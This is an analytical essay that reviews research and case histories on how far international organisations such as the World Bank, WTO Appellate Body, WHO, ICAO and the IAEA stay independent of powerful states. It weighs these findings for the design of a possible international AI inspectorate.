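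They conclude that World Bank staff themselves speed up programmes for countries friendly to the United States, sometimes dropping conditions in the process, and impose more burdensome conditions on countries that the United States considers a problem. Some staff may do this deliberately, to show the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, that the Bank serves its interests. Others may share the US government's outlook. The Bank is based in Washington, an American traditionally leads it, and Americans made up a quarter of its staff between 2006 and 2015, compared with 6 percent for Indians, the next largest nationality.

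Clark and Dolan don't try to separate these two motives. They argue that when one state can fill an organisation with like-minded people, the theory that the staff are in charge and the theory that the state is in charge predict the same thing.

The case for silent control rests heavily on the failure to find an effect. Only ten countries hold temporary council seats at any time, and some don't borrow from the Bank, so a modest effect would be easy to miss. Staff have an obvious reason to deny political interference, and many would never hear about a phone call to the Bank's president. The contrast with the IMF is also less clear than it looks, because Stone left out reforms that a government must complete before the loan is approved, while Clark and Dolan counted only those.

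Shared economic beliefs could also explain the link between votes and conditions. Some of the IMF studies that Clark and Dolan cite found that staff give easier terms to governments whose officials share their free-market beliefs. A country that elects a free-market government might start voting with the United States and also need fewer reforms, without anyone at the Bank considering American wishes. Competition from other donors can also lead to leniency. In a 2017 study that Clark and Dolan mention, Hernandez argues that the Bank attaches fewer conditions to loans for African countries that receive aid from emerging donors such as China.

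Kersting and Kilby (2016), in *Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?*, re-examined four earlier studies and found that the signs of American influence over the World Bank came from years of divided government, when the president's opponents held power in Congress. Presidents have less control over America's own foreign aid in those years, so they may turn to the Bank instead. *World Bank Independence* (Fleck and Kilby, 2001, later revised) examined lending to 110 countries between 1968 and 2002 and found that American influence varied between administrations.

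These swings are hard to explain by a culture that staff share without noticing, since such a culture should change slowly and shouldn't depend on who controls Congress. Active pressure explains them more easily, though staff who follow Washington politics closely could also produce them. American officials may intervene over the loans they care about most and leave the detailed terms to the staff.

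A few studies find less political influence at the World Bank. Clark and Dolan cite one by Malik and Stone on individual projects and how multinational companies try to influence them.

### How researchers measure salience

Researchers can't directly measure how much an American president cares about a particular loan, so they use proxies, each of which can be misleading: American aid to the borrower, the borrower's votes at the UN, its debts to American banks, or whether it has a seat on the Security Council.

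Aid goes to poor countries and disaster areas as well as to useful allies. It also partly substitutes for the IMF loans that researchers want to explain. Stone points out that in an emergency the IMF can lend faster than America's aid agency, and without approval from Congress. A country might matter so much to Washington that it gets an IMF programme instead of aid, and a researcher relying on aid figures would record it as unimportant.

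Clark and Dolan use UN votes to measure how important a borrower is to the United States. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, uses the same kind of data to measure whether an organisation's members have similar interests. Votes measure agreement, but a state can care intensely about a country that votes against it. A fair test of the low-salience claim therefore has to measure how much a state cares about a country separately from how often the two agree.

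Bank lending measures how much private firms could lose, but a country can be vital to American security and owe American banks nothing. Countries with big debts also need big loans for ordinary economic reasons, so a link between bank lending and loan size is weak evidence by itself. Council seats are a better measure because their timing is nearly unrelated to a borrower's economy, but every seat counts the same in the data, whether or not an important vote is coming up.

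All four proxies measure how much a state cares about a borrower, while the low-salience claim is mostly about how much states care about a subject, such as postal services or weapons. The IMF and World Bank studies support the idea that states interfere more in the decisions they care more about within a single body. These studies can't show whether a postal union is freer from interference than a weapons inspectorate.

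Lending also differs from inspection in whom it affects, which probably makes these results too optimistic for AI. In the studies above, the decisions fall on other countries, and the United States interferes to help a friend. An AI inspectorate's most important findings would be about the United States and China themselves. Lall makes a similar point about the limits of Stone's theory in *Beyond Institutional Design*. He argues that IMF decisions rarely affect powerful states directly, whereas most organisations' policies apply to every member, which gives powerful states a reason to break the formal rules much more often.

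Inspections would also be harder to study, because a researcher can compare the conditions on two loans to similar economies but can't easily tell whether an inspectorate that reported no violations was lenient or had none to find. Stone's lending data end in 2002 and Clark and Dolan's in 2018, so they don't show how the United States has treated either lender since.

### Independence on paper and in practice

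Researchers who compare whole organisations usually score their independence by reading their rules. Haftel and Thompson's 2006 index works largely this way, as do Hooghe and Marks's separate scores for delegation and pooling.

A recent version by Bauer, Eckhard and colleagues, in *Means of Bureaucratic Influence*, gives a secretariat up to one point on each of eight indicators. Four of them concern its ability to form a view of its own:

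- how far its staff come from the same few countries
- how many of them have permanent jobs
- how many of its leaders rose from inside the organisation
- how prominent its research units are.

The other four concern its ability to act:

- its control over the agenda
- its power to punish members
- the size of its staff
- the source of its money, where earning its own income scores highest, compulsory dues come next and voluntary contributions score lowest.

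The first indicator shows how much these scores depend on the researcher's theory. Bauer and colleagues count shared nationality among staff as a source of autonomy, because a cohesive staff can act together. The World Bank's large share of American staff would therefore raise its autonomy score, but Clark and Dolan use the same fact to explain why the Bank serves American interests.

Bauer and colleagues also interviewed staff at nine secretariats about their behaviour. Some secretariats try to work out what governments want and deliver it, while others push their own ideas. How assertive a secretariat was had no clear relationship with its formal autonomy. The interviews can't establish much more than this, because they cover only nine secretariats and rely on staff describing themselves.

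Lall found a similar gap across 53 organisations. He scored each one twice on the same six points: whether the staff propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the agenda, whether members decide by majority, and whether the organisation can raise money from private donors or earn its own. He based one score on the formal rules and the other on financial accounts and a survey of the organisations' heads, all of whom eventually replied.

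The correlation between the two scores was 0.35, which is not statistically significant in a sample of this size. At that level, the rules account for about 12 percent of the variation in practice. The two rounded scores differed in almost four-fifths of the organisations, and by at least two points in about 40 percent of those organisations.

Lall then compared both scores with performance ratings from five donor governments: Britain, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. Organisations with more autonomy in practice performed better, and the relationship was strong in five of his six main tests. Autonomy on paper made no reliable difference in any of them. The donors' ratings broadly agreed with surveys that included governments and other groups in developing countries, which is some evidence that the donors weren't just rewarding organisations that suited them.

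Cause and effect are harder to separate, because governments may give more freedom to organisations that already work well. Lall tried to address this by statistically isolating the part of autonomy that comes from doing technically complex work. He acknowledges that the method fails if complexity affects performance other than through autonomy, for instance because progress on technical tasks is easier to demonstrate.

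His comparison of two UN food agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP), illustrates the gap. Both have almost universal membership, about 4,000 staff each and, on paper, strong secretariats.

| | FAO rules | FAO in practice | WFP in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes policy | The Director-General | Committees of state delegates | The staff |
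| How the governing body decides | Usually by majority | Almost always by consensus | Usually by consensus, with majority votes common on sensitive matters |
| Contributions from non-state donors | No explicit permission | 12% | 15% |
| Share of income it earns itself | Permitted | 3% | 5% |

According to Lall, governments gave the FAO a strong secretariat in 1945 because they assumed food security wouldn't seriously threaten national interests. In 1946 its officials proposed a World Food Board as part of an effort to create a global food reserve for emergencies. The major Western food producers, led by the United States, blocked it because they feared it would lower farm prices. From 1980, rich countries also delayed or withheld contributions and occasionally threatened to leave. The FAO's history fits the more worrying version of the low-salience claim, in which governments take back an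 organisation's freedom once its work affects them.

The WFP's history fits this explanation less well. Its founders made a similar assumption about national interests and it works on a closely related subject, yet it kept most of its freedom. Money explains little of the difference, since the two agencies depend on governments to a similar degree. Lall argues more broadly that a secretariat keeps its freedom when its work is too technical for governments to follow easily and when it has well-resourced partners with a reason to defend it. His statistics support both parts. There may also be a simpler reason, since a food exporter has less to fear from an agency that delivers food aid than from one that might lower world prices.

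Lall checks whether differences in subject and in the balance of power among members explain his results, and they don't. But he doesn't measure salience directly, and highly technical bodies may be the ones that presidents and prime ministers ignore. If so, some of the freedom he attributes to expertise comes from low salience.

His measure of autonomy in practice also misses anticipated control. It records whether the staff draft the budget, but staff who draft what the United States wants get the same score as staff who ignore its wishes. The timid director of the invented AI inspectorate could therefore score well, and so could the World Bank, even if Clark and Dolan are right about it.

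Johnson found that organisations are subject to fewer formal controls when existing international officials help to design them. But the link between rules and practice is weak, so fewer formal vetoes may not make a secretariat much freer.

States still take the rules seriously when they write them. In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans looked at how often founding treaties include a clause that lets members leave. Such clauses appear in the treaties of 41 percent of organisations that decide unanimously, 57 percent of those that decide by majority with one vote per state, and 77 percent of those with weighted votes, which usually favour powerful states. They interpret these clauses as insurance for weak states, which want a way out if they can't block decisions. An adviser to the US State Department made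 the same argument during negotiations over the IMF's rules, saying that small countries' right to withdraw would restrain the large ones.

These percentages compare groups of treaties, so they don't prove that weighted voting causes states to add exit clauses. Organisations with weighted votes may differ in other ways; many of them are banks, for example. Powerful states can use the clauses too. Daßler and colleagues report that exit clauses have not made withdrawal more likely. But they also report that as power shifts, major powers increasingly use both vetoes and exit clauses, sometimes to extort concessions or sabotage the organisation.

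### Organisations that nobody interferes with

Powerful states may leave a body alone because it does nothing that could bother them. Gray studied 70 economic organisations that promote free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013, and classified each one for each year as alive, dead or what she calls a zombie. An organisation was dead if a standard yearbook of international organisations didn't list it or listed it as inactive. If it was still meeting, she compared trade among its members with what economists would expect from the size of their economies, the distance between them and links such as a shared language. The organisation was alive if its members traded at least that much and a zombie if they traded less. Zombies have open offices and meet occasionally but make little progress towards their goals.

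Gray classified about 52 percent of the organisations as alive, 38 percent as zombies and 10 percent as dead. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organisation, went eighteen years without a full meeting, until 2012. A data set that Gray criticises still counted it as an ordinary organisation. A researcher could easily mistake its inactivity for independence.

Gray's results suggest that autonomy is different from neglect. She measured autonomy on Haftel's scale, which runs from 0, for organisations with no institutions above the member governments, to 5, for those where such institutions make the main decisions. The scale covers what happens in practice as well as what the treaty provides for. Organisations with more autonomy were more likely to be alive and less likely to be dead or zombies. The location of the headquarters also mattered, which Gray attributes to the difficulty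 of attracting good staff. She measured how hard a city was to live in by the extra pay the US State Department gives employees posted there, which was nothing in Brussels, 25 percent in Jakarta and 50 percent in Freetown.

Trade is a crude measure of whether an organisation is working. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade, but it took up security in 1990 and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping structure. Governments that really want an organisation to succeed may also be the ones that both give its staff more power and remove trade barriers. Gray controls for how similarly the members vote at the UN and how ambitious their agreement is, but neither measures how much their leaders cared.

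Low salience doesn't reliably give an organisation freedom, because governments that stop caring about it may stop paying their dues, send junior delegates and leave posts vacant. An AI panel could meet regularly for years and avoid conflict with the United States and China by publishing nothing that affected either of them.

Inactivity is normal for some bodies, though. Gray notes that states may set up security organisations to lie dormant until needed. Her example is the Regional Security System in the Caribbean, which has done little since the 1983 invasion of Grenada apart from sending troops to occasional exercises.

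## Case histories of technical bodies before and after powerful states took notice

Statistical comparisons between organisations can't easily show whether governments take back a body's freedom once its work starts to matter, because organisations differ in so many other ways. Following one organisation over time reduces this problem, since its charter, voting rules and subject stay roughly the same while a powerful state's interest in it changes. If the more worrying version of the low-salience claim is right, the body should act freely for years and then lose that freedom soon after a powerful state begins to care.

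The histories of the international bodies for post, trade disputes, health and aviation fit this pattern to varying degrees. In most of them, the powerful state was the United States.

### The Universal Postal Union

The Universal Postal Union (UPU) has coordinated international mail since 1874. Its member states set terminal dues, the fees that one country's post office pays another for delivering its letters and small packets. Under a system dating from 1969, post offices in rich countries paid more than those in poor ones, and China was among the countries that paid less.

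Online shopping turned the Universal Postal Union's delivery rates into a trade dispute. Sellers in China were sending American buyers large numbers of small packets, and the US Postal Service had to deliver them for less than delivery cost. Peter Navarro, President Trump's trade adviser, put the annual loss at about $500 million, though he was the leading advocate of changing the system. In August 2018 Trump demanded rates that covered the cost of delivery. In October his government gave formal notice that the United States would leave the union in a year.

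The deadline led the UPU's governing council to speed up its discussions and put three proposals to the members, who voted by post to hold a special congress in Geneva in September 2019. The congress was only the third of its kind in the union's history. According to the UPU's report of the session, Navarro told the delegates that the meeting itself showed how far the American campaign had come.

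On the first day, delegates rejected the United States' proposal to let every country set its own rates immediately. CEP-Research's *UPU members reject US-backed option to shake up terminal dues* (2019) reports the secret ballot as 78 against, 57 in favour and 9 abstentions. The next day the delegates approved a compromise without a vote. As the UPU described the terms, countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letter post a year could set their own rates from July 2020, with protections for poorer countries that handled little mail. The United States was well above the threshold, and Navarro had already called a version of this plan acceptable. The United States withdrew its notice. A Chinese postal official said China expected to pay almost three times as much as before.

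The United States won because the other members didn't want it to leave, which is an example of what Stone calls structural power. Its formal power can't explain the result, because it had no veto in the UPU and had just been outvoted. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also count the episode as a successful threat to leave, and their *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) reports that governments don't carry out about 90 percent of such threats.

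The case fits the low-salience claim well, since the old system lasted half a century and gave way within a year of the American notice. However, the UPU's staff had never set the rates. The United States overrode a bargain among governments, so the case shows how little protection a majority vote gives against a member the others need, but it is weaker evidence about the independence of officials. The union kept all its members and its ordinary work, and the majority still refused the option the United States liked best.

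### The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) was designed to settle disputes in two stages. A panel of three people rules first, and the losing government can then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges who serve four-year terms, renewable once. A ruling takes effect unless every member, including the government that won, agrees to reject it.

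Cortell and Peterson, in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, describe how the judges used this protection to widen their role. In a 1997 dispute over European banana imports, they let the Caribbean state of St Lucia bring a private lawyer, which no government had done in fifty years of international trade disputes. The United States and other members disliked the decision. The judges also ruled that they could accept written arguments from campaign groups and other outsiders. Most members objected, and Mexico's representative pointed out that the negotiators had considered this idea and left it out of the treaty. But a few members, this time including the United States, supported the judges, so there was no consensus to overrule them.

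In November 2000, the WTO's appeal judges published a procedure for outsiders to submit arguments in a dispute over asbestos. Members objected and called a special meeting, whose chair told the judges to use "extreme caution" in future. The judges then rejected all seventeen submissions made under the procedure. Their rulings were almost impossible to overturn, and members were too divided to change the rules, but Cortell and Peterson think the judges retreated to protect their standing with governments.

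The United States turned against the court mainly because of its rulings on trade itself. Several went against American duties on imports that US officials considered unfairly cheap, and those officials argued that the judges were inventing obligations no government had accepted. US officials now list 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

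The United States could not block rulings by the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, but it could block the appointment of judges, which requires the agreement of every member. The Obama administration blocked a judge's second term in 2016, and the Trump administration then blocked all appointments. An appeal needs three judges, so when the terms of two of the last three ended in December 2019, the body could no longer hear cases.

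Stone predicted that judges would resist informal influence over particular rulings. They largely did, which may be why the United States attacked the court instead. Cortell and Peterson, writing before the blockage, thought the need for consensus protected the judges. It did protect their rulings, but it also let one government prevent their replacement. A right to publish findings without a vote would do little for an AI inspectorate if any one member could keep the director's post empty.

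The WTO's appeals court still has no judges. On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start selecting new ones. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stop the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one can hear. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that the head of the WTO's legal division counted 25 of these "appeals into the void", four of them in the previous year.

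Other governments have rebuilt part of the system. In 2020 a group including China, Brazil and the European Union set up a temporary arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals between its members. The United States has not joined. EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports 61 members and two resolved appeals. Many governments outside the arrangement choose not to appeal.

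WTO members still bring disputes, but at about half the usual rate. They brought 22 over a recent two-year period, compared with an average of about 20 a year since the WTO opened in 1995. Brazil's 2026 complaint against American tariffs is number 646. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called it a myth that the system isn't functioning. She has a point, since members continue to use it.

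Brazil's case also shows which parts of the WTO's dispute system still work. The United States blocked Brazil's request for a panel on 24 November, but Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026) explains that a government can block a request only once, so Brazil could get the panel by asking again in December. The panel could then rule against the United States, and the United States could appeal to the Appellate Body, which is unable to hear the case.

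Some signs also suggest pressure on the WTO's staff, but they are hard to interpret. Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026) noted that the secretariat published no news item on the dispute meeting of 27 October 2026, an omission that had been very rare since 2008. At that meeting the American delegate warned against reports that summarise members' views, but was referring to the chair's account of an informal session. A spokesman replied that the policy hadn't changed and that not every meeting needs a story. The secretariat did publish a detailed account of the November meeting, including the American refusal to appoint judges, so the single omission is weak evidence that staff were holding back in anticipation of American pressure.

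The low-salience claim explains how the court ended better than it explains how long it lasted. Trade disputes mattered to the United States from the beginning, yet for about two decades the judges ruled against it and their rulings stood. American officials had helped create a strong court because they expected to win cases in it. They turned against it when they decided it was doing American interests more harm than good. This looks more like Stone's account, in which a state acts when it cares about a decision and dislikes it.

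### The World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) has been freest when giving expert advice, its most sensitive work. Cortell and Peterson attribute this to rules that differ by task. The staff can publish expert advice on their own authority, and no group of member states, however large, can alter it. But member states must approve the budget and new regulations by a two-thirds majority, so the staff need allies among them to pass either.

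Disease outbreaks fell in between. Under the old health regulations, governments had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO could publicise only what they reported. In 1970 Guinea refused to report a cholera outbreak despite repeated appeals. The director-general, Marcelino Candau, announced it anyway, using information from other sources. He admitted he was acting outside the regulations but argued that WHO's constitution required him to fight epidemics. His governing board had approved, and little happened to him or to WHO as a result, but the staff didn't announce an outbreak this way again for decades.

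From 1995 they pressed governments to change the rules. In 1997, well before governments agreed, they began using an electronic network that searched unofficial sources for signs of outbreaks. Members formally approved the practice only in 2001.

In February 2003 WHO staff learned of SARS, a deadly new respiratory disease spreading in southern China. China had no legal duty to report it. WHO officials publicly accused the Chinese government of keeping WHO experts out of Guangdong province, and in March and April they warned travellers to avoid Hong Kong, Toronto, Taiwan and parts of China. China and Canada complained about the damage to trade and tourism. Some WHO staff had also objected to the warnings, fearing for the organisation's reputation if they proved exaggerated. In May the member states voted unanimously that the director-general should keep using unofficial reports and alert the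 world to serious threats.

In this case salience rose sharply and the staff gained authority, the opposite of what the low-salience claim predicts. The travel warnings hurt a few members, but nearly all the others wanted to know where the disease was. Staff could publish the warnings without anyone's permission, and news coverage carried them straight to travellers. The argument from credibility fits better, because frightened governments valued warnings that the affected state couldn't block. The United States, WHO's largest contributor, was not the state being embarrassed, so the episode doesn't show how WHO would have fared against it.

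WHO has been much less free where it depends on money. Its budget grew quickly in the 1960s with the support of developing countries, but in 1967 the director-general agreed to limit its growth because he feared losing the main donors. In 1989 the Palestine Liberation Organization applied for membership, and the United States threatened to withhold its contribution, about a quarter of the budget, if the other members accepted the application. Hiroshi Nakajima, then director-general, lobbied members to put WHO's survival first and arranged a compromise. The threat worked partly because WHO's own staff persuaded the members.

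By the early 2000s, compulsory dues provided nearly $900 million of WHO's two-year budget, while voluntary contributions and money from other organisations provided about $1.3 billion. Daugirdas, in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, writes that by 2012 the Gates Foundation was the second-largest contributor after the United States and had earmarked nearly all its money for projects it chose. Developing countries then led a successful campaign for rules on how WHO deals with private donors. Daugirdas sees this as evidence that states can still limit private influence when they want to, although such rules don't replace the donors' money.

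The Covid-19 pandemic escalated WHO's conflict with the United States. In January 2020 WHO's director-general publicly praised China's response to the new virus, whereas WHO had confronted Beijing over SARS in 2003. President Trump accused WHO of deferring to China and gave notice that the United States would leave. President Biden cancelled the notice in 2021. Trump gave notice again on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the United States left a year later.

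The loss of money affected WHO before the exit was complete. In May 2025 the member states approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, down from the $5.3 billion originally proposed, and WHO later announced that it would cut nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. The member states also agreed to raise compulsory dues by 20 percent, so a larger share of the smaller budget should come without a donor's instructions.

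The effect of the US withdrawal on WHO's conduct is harder to judge. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that members found it easier to agree on a pandemic treaty once the United States had left the talks. That is possible, but the United States had taken part in the negotiations for years, so its absence can explain only part of the outcome. By leaving, the United States also gave up its vote and can no longer threaten to leave. It can still hold out the prospect of returning, which may matter to WHO's staff because about half of the countries that leave an organisation eventually rejoin.

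### The International Civil Aviation Organization

Of the four bodies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets safety standards for international flights, has come closest to being left alone by powerful states to do technical work. Since 1999 its auditors have checked whether each member state has the laws, trained inspectors and licensing procedures it needs to supervise its own airlines. They don't inspect the airlines themselves. When they find serious gaps in a government's supervision, they warn other governments. ICAO can't ground an aircraft or fine anyone, but other countries can restrict flights in response to what it finds.

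Powerful states do take an interest in ICAO's audits. The United States has good reason to want weak regulators exposed, because Americans fly on foreign airlines and foreign airlines land at American airports. It has also run its own assessments of foreign regulators since 1992, and if a country fails, it can stop that country's airlines from adding routes to the United States. ICAO's audits have stayed technical mainly because the leading states and the auditors want the same thing from them, much as the IMF's main shareholders usually agree with its staff.

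This agreement also makes the audits a poor test of independence. The worst findings tend to concern poor countries with few inspectors, so the auditors have seldom had to choose between their evidence and the wishes of the United States or China. ICAO has been less free where a powerful state does object. It invited Taiwan to its assembly as a guest in 2013 but not in 2016, after relations between Beijing and Taipei had worsened, even though Taiwan's airspace was just as busy. An organisation can therefore have a great deal of freedom to audit safety systems but very little to decide who attends its meetings.

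### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. For the UN bodies, "withdrawal" meant ending participation or funding as far as the law allowed. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), in the Federal Register, lists all 66. They include the International Cotton Advisory Committee, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and a forum of European highway laboratories. The UN's climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are also on the list.

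Low salience did not protect the cotton committee from the United States, and obscure bodies made up much of the list. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and chose to leave only a handful. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, coalitions or funds. A few of the UN entries, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the United States had no membership to give up.

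These exits affected little American funding. The Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support* compared the list with the 160 organisations that the United States funded in 2023. The United States was leaving 22 of them, including WHO and the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, whose exits Trump had announced separately. Those 22 had received 4 percent of the money, and the share falls below 1 percent without WHO and UNESCO. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute separately estimated that the 66 bodies received less than 3 percent of American contributions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026). The political consequences were also small. Good Authority's *Trump plans to pull the U.S. out of dozens of organizations* noted that even major newspapers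 gave the exits little coverage.

CSIS's *Opting Out*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, found that the list concentrated on climate, gender and sustainable development, subjects on which the administration had already taken dramatic action at home. The administration cared about these subjects and disagreed with the bodies that worked on them, so the ease of leaving doesn't explain the whole list. It included the climate panel, even though the panel's assessments bind nobody.

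The United States stayed in ICAO and in the agencies for shipping, telecommunications and nuclear energy. Most voters have probably never heard of the shipping agency, but American companies depend on its rules. The United States also kept its places at the Security Council and the World Bank, where it has a veto or the largest vote. So the technical bodies it stayed in were mostly ones it needed or could influence. A body may escape a powerful state's control if that state doesn't care about it, but the state then has little reason to remain a member.

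Leaving a body doesn't give a state control over it, though. CSIS expects smaller organisations that never relied on American money or leadership to carry on much as before, and a committee that the United States has left may even speak more freely. The damage is greater where the departing member supplied money, data or expertise that nobody else can replace.

The United States may gain more influence by cutting funding to the organisations it remains in than by leaving the 66 others. The Center for Global Development reports that the administration asked Congress for core funding for 25 organisations in 2026, compared with 74 that received it in 2024, and proposed cutting the total from about $4 billion to $1 billion. Congress looked likely to restore much of the money. But an organisation waiting for an unpaid contribution has more reason to avoid offending the donor than one the donor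 has already left.

### What so few cases can establish

The postal union, the trade court and WHO are well known in this field because the United States attacked them, and ICAO is a convenient contrast because the United States left it alone. Choosing cases this way makes intervention look more common than it is. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations, and found no upward trend. They also found that states were no more likely to leave organisations with strong powers than those with weak powers. Their data cover only withdrawals, so they leave out other forms of pressure, such as blocking judges' appointments or quietly threatening to cut funding.

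Trump was president during the postal threat, the trade court's loss of quorum and both withdrawal notices to WHO. His hostility to international organisations could therefore also explain much of what looks like an effect of rising salience. WHO is the clearest example, since Biden reversed the first withdrawal during a pandemic, when global health was highly salient. The trade court is evidence against this explanation, because the Obama administration blocked a judge before Trump took office and the Biden administration continued the blockage.

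Cortell and Peterson acknowledge similar limits in their own study. They say their cases can only show whether the argument is plausible, that they can't separate the effects of voting rules and staff discretion, and that there is little evidence of what key officials wanted. Their WHO history also ends with the success against SARS, and a history that began in 2020 would give a much less confident picture of the same organisation.

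A stronger test would list all technical bodies, measure each one's importance to the leading states in advance, and then count how often those states intervened. Postal rates would be fairly easy to include, because the volume and cost of packets from China can indicate the issue's importance independently of how the United States responded. Weapons inspectorates would be harder, because their work mattered to powerful states from the start, so there is no earlier period for comparison.

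## Case histories of weapons inspectorates

Weapons inspectors work on subjects that presidents follow personally. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 before inspectors had finished their work, and Israel bombed Iran in 2025 a day after governments voted on inspectors' findings. If the low-salience claim is right, these inspectors should have almost no independence.

The prediction is easier to test if we divide an inspectorate's autonomy into three parts. Autonomy to report is the freedom to publish what inspectors find. Autonomy to choose targets is the freedom to decide where they look. Autonomy to enforce is the power to make an offender comply. An inspectorate can have one of these without the others, and powerful states have treated them very differently.

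### The UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created an inspectorate called UNSCOM to find and destroy them, and gave the nuclear part of the work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Because Iraq had been defeated, it couldn't bargain over the terms. UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere without notice, which few states would grant in a treaty.

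UNSCOM depended on other governments to carry out its inspections. They lent it most of its experts and paid their salaries, and the United States flew a spy plane for it. The inspectors needed this help because Iraq was hiding things, including a biological weapons programme that it denied for four years, until 1995. From 1996, UNSCOM also used equipment and expertise from American, British and Israeli intelligence to intercept the radio traffic of the Iraqi units that moved material away before inspections.

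In early 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq for its own purposes. According to the Post, American agents had hidden listening equipment in the inspectors' remote cameras and relay stations without telling the UN, and had eavesdropped on Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. American officials said they had gathered intelligence to help the inspectors. The two purposes were hard to separate because the security services that hid Iraq's weapons documents also protected Saddam Hussein, so following their radio communications could help locate both the documents and him.

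The United States may also have held the inspectors back at times. Scott Ritter, an American who led many of the surprise visits, resigned in August 1998 and accused the US government of stopping inspections when a confrontation with Iraq would have been inconvenient. Richard Butler, who ran UNSCOM, said the decisions had been his own.

That December Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The inspectors left, and within a day the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. Its inspectors had been free to report and had found a great deal. The United States damaged their credibility without changing their findings, because the spying gave Iraq, Russia and others a good reason to treat the inspectors as an arm of American policy.

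In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, an inspectorate meant to correct these weaknesses. UNMOVIC hired its inspectors as UN employees and paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue, so no single government could cut off their salaries. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from national intelligence agencies but refused to give information in return.

### How member states control the IAEA

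The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries don't use it for weapons. Its Board of Governors has 35 seats. The outgoing Board fills 13 of them with countries with advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all members elects the other 22. In practice, the 13 always include the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. No country has a veto. The Board decides most questions by simple majority, but it needs a two-thirds majority to approve a budget or choose the Director General, who serves renewable four-year terms.

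The Board also controls the mandate. In June 2026, when a nuclear deal between the United States and Iran looked close, Director General Rafael Grossi said he would need the Board's permission before his inspectors could verify it (The Korea Times, *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal*, 2026).

The inspectors' right to enter a country comes from a safeguards agreement between that country and the IAEA. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The state declares what it has and where. Inspectors then check the accounts, measure the material, take samples, and install cameras and seals. The IAEA then decides whether anything is missing. Many states have also signed an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places and look for undeclared activity.

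Even under these agreements, the inspected state can reject individual inspectors. In 2023 Iran used this right to exclude several of the most experienced ones.

When inspectors find a breach, the Director General informs the Board, which decides whether the breach amounts to non-compliance. Under the IAEA's statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council. But the Board has a good deal of freedom over when to do so, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out. IAEA staff establish the facts, but the governments on the Board judge them, and the governments on the Security Council, five of which have vetoes, decide whether to act.

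The IAEA has no spies, so it often relies on member states to tell it where to look. In 1992 its own laboratory tests showed that North Korea had probably produced more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite photographs then showed two sites where North Korea seemed to have hidden nuclear waste. The IAEA asked to inspect them and North Korea refused. Without the photographs, the inspectors might not have known which sites to ask to inspect.

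### Iraq in 2003 and ElBaradei's third term

The IAEA's best-known act of independence was its reporting on Iraq before the American invasion. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson call this a notable demonstration of political independence and attribute the IAEA's success partly to a secretariat well insulated from politics. They are among those who want AI governance to learn from the agency.

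By March 2003 IAEA inspectors had made more than 200 visits to 141 sites in Iraq. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that the aluminium tubes American officials had linked to uranium enrichment were probably for rockets. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. An American-led investigation after the invasion found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

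The Niger documents show that an oversight body can depend on a powerful state for information and still disagree with that state. The IAEA had to ask the United States for the documents and waited weeks for them, but its staff then quickly found names and dates that couldn't be right. Governments can withhold intelligence from inspectors, but if they share it, the inspectors can check it.

ElBaradei's findings embarrassed the United States on an issue it was about to go to war over. The low-salience claim can't easily explain why he was free to publish them. It better explains what followed, when the United States invaded anyway and the IAEA couldn't delay it.

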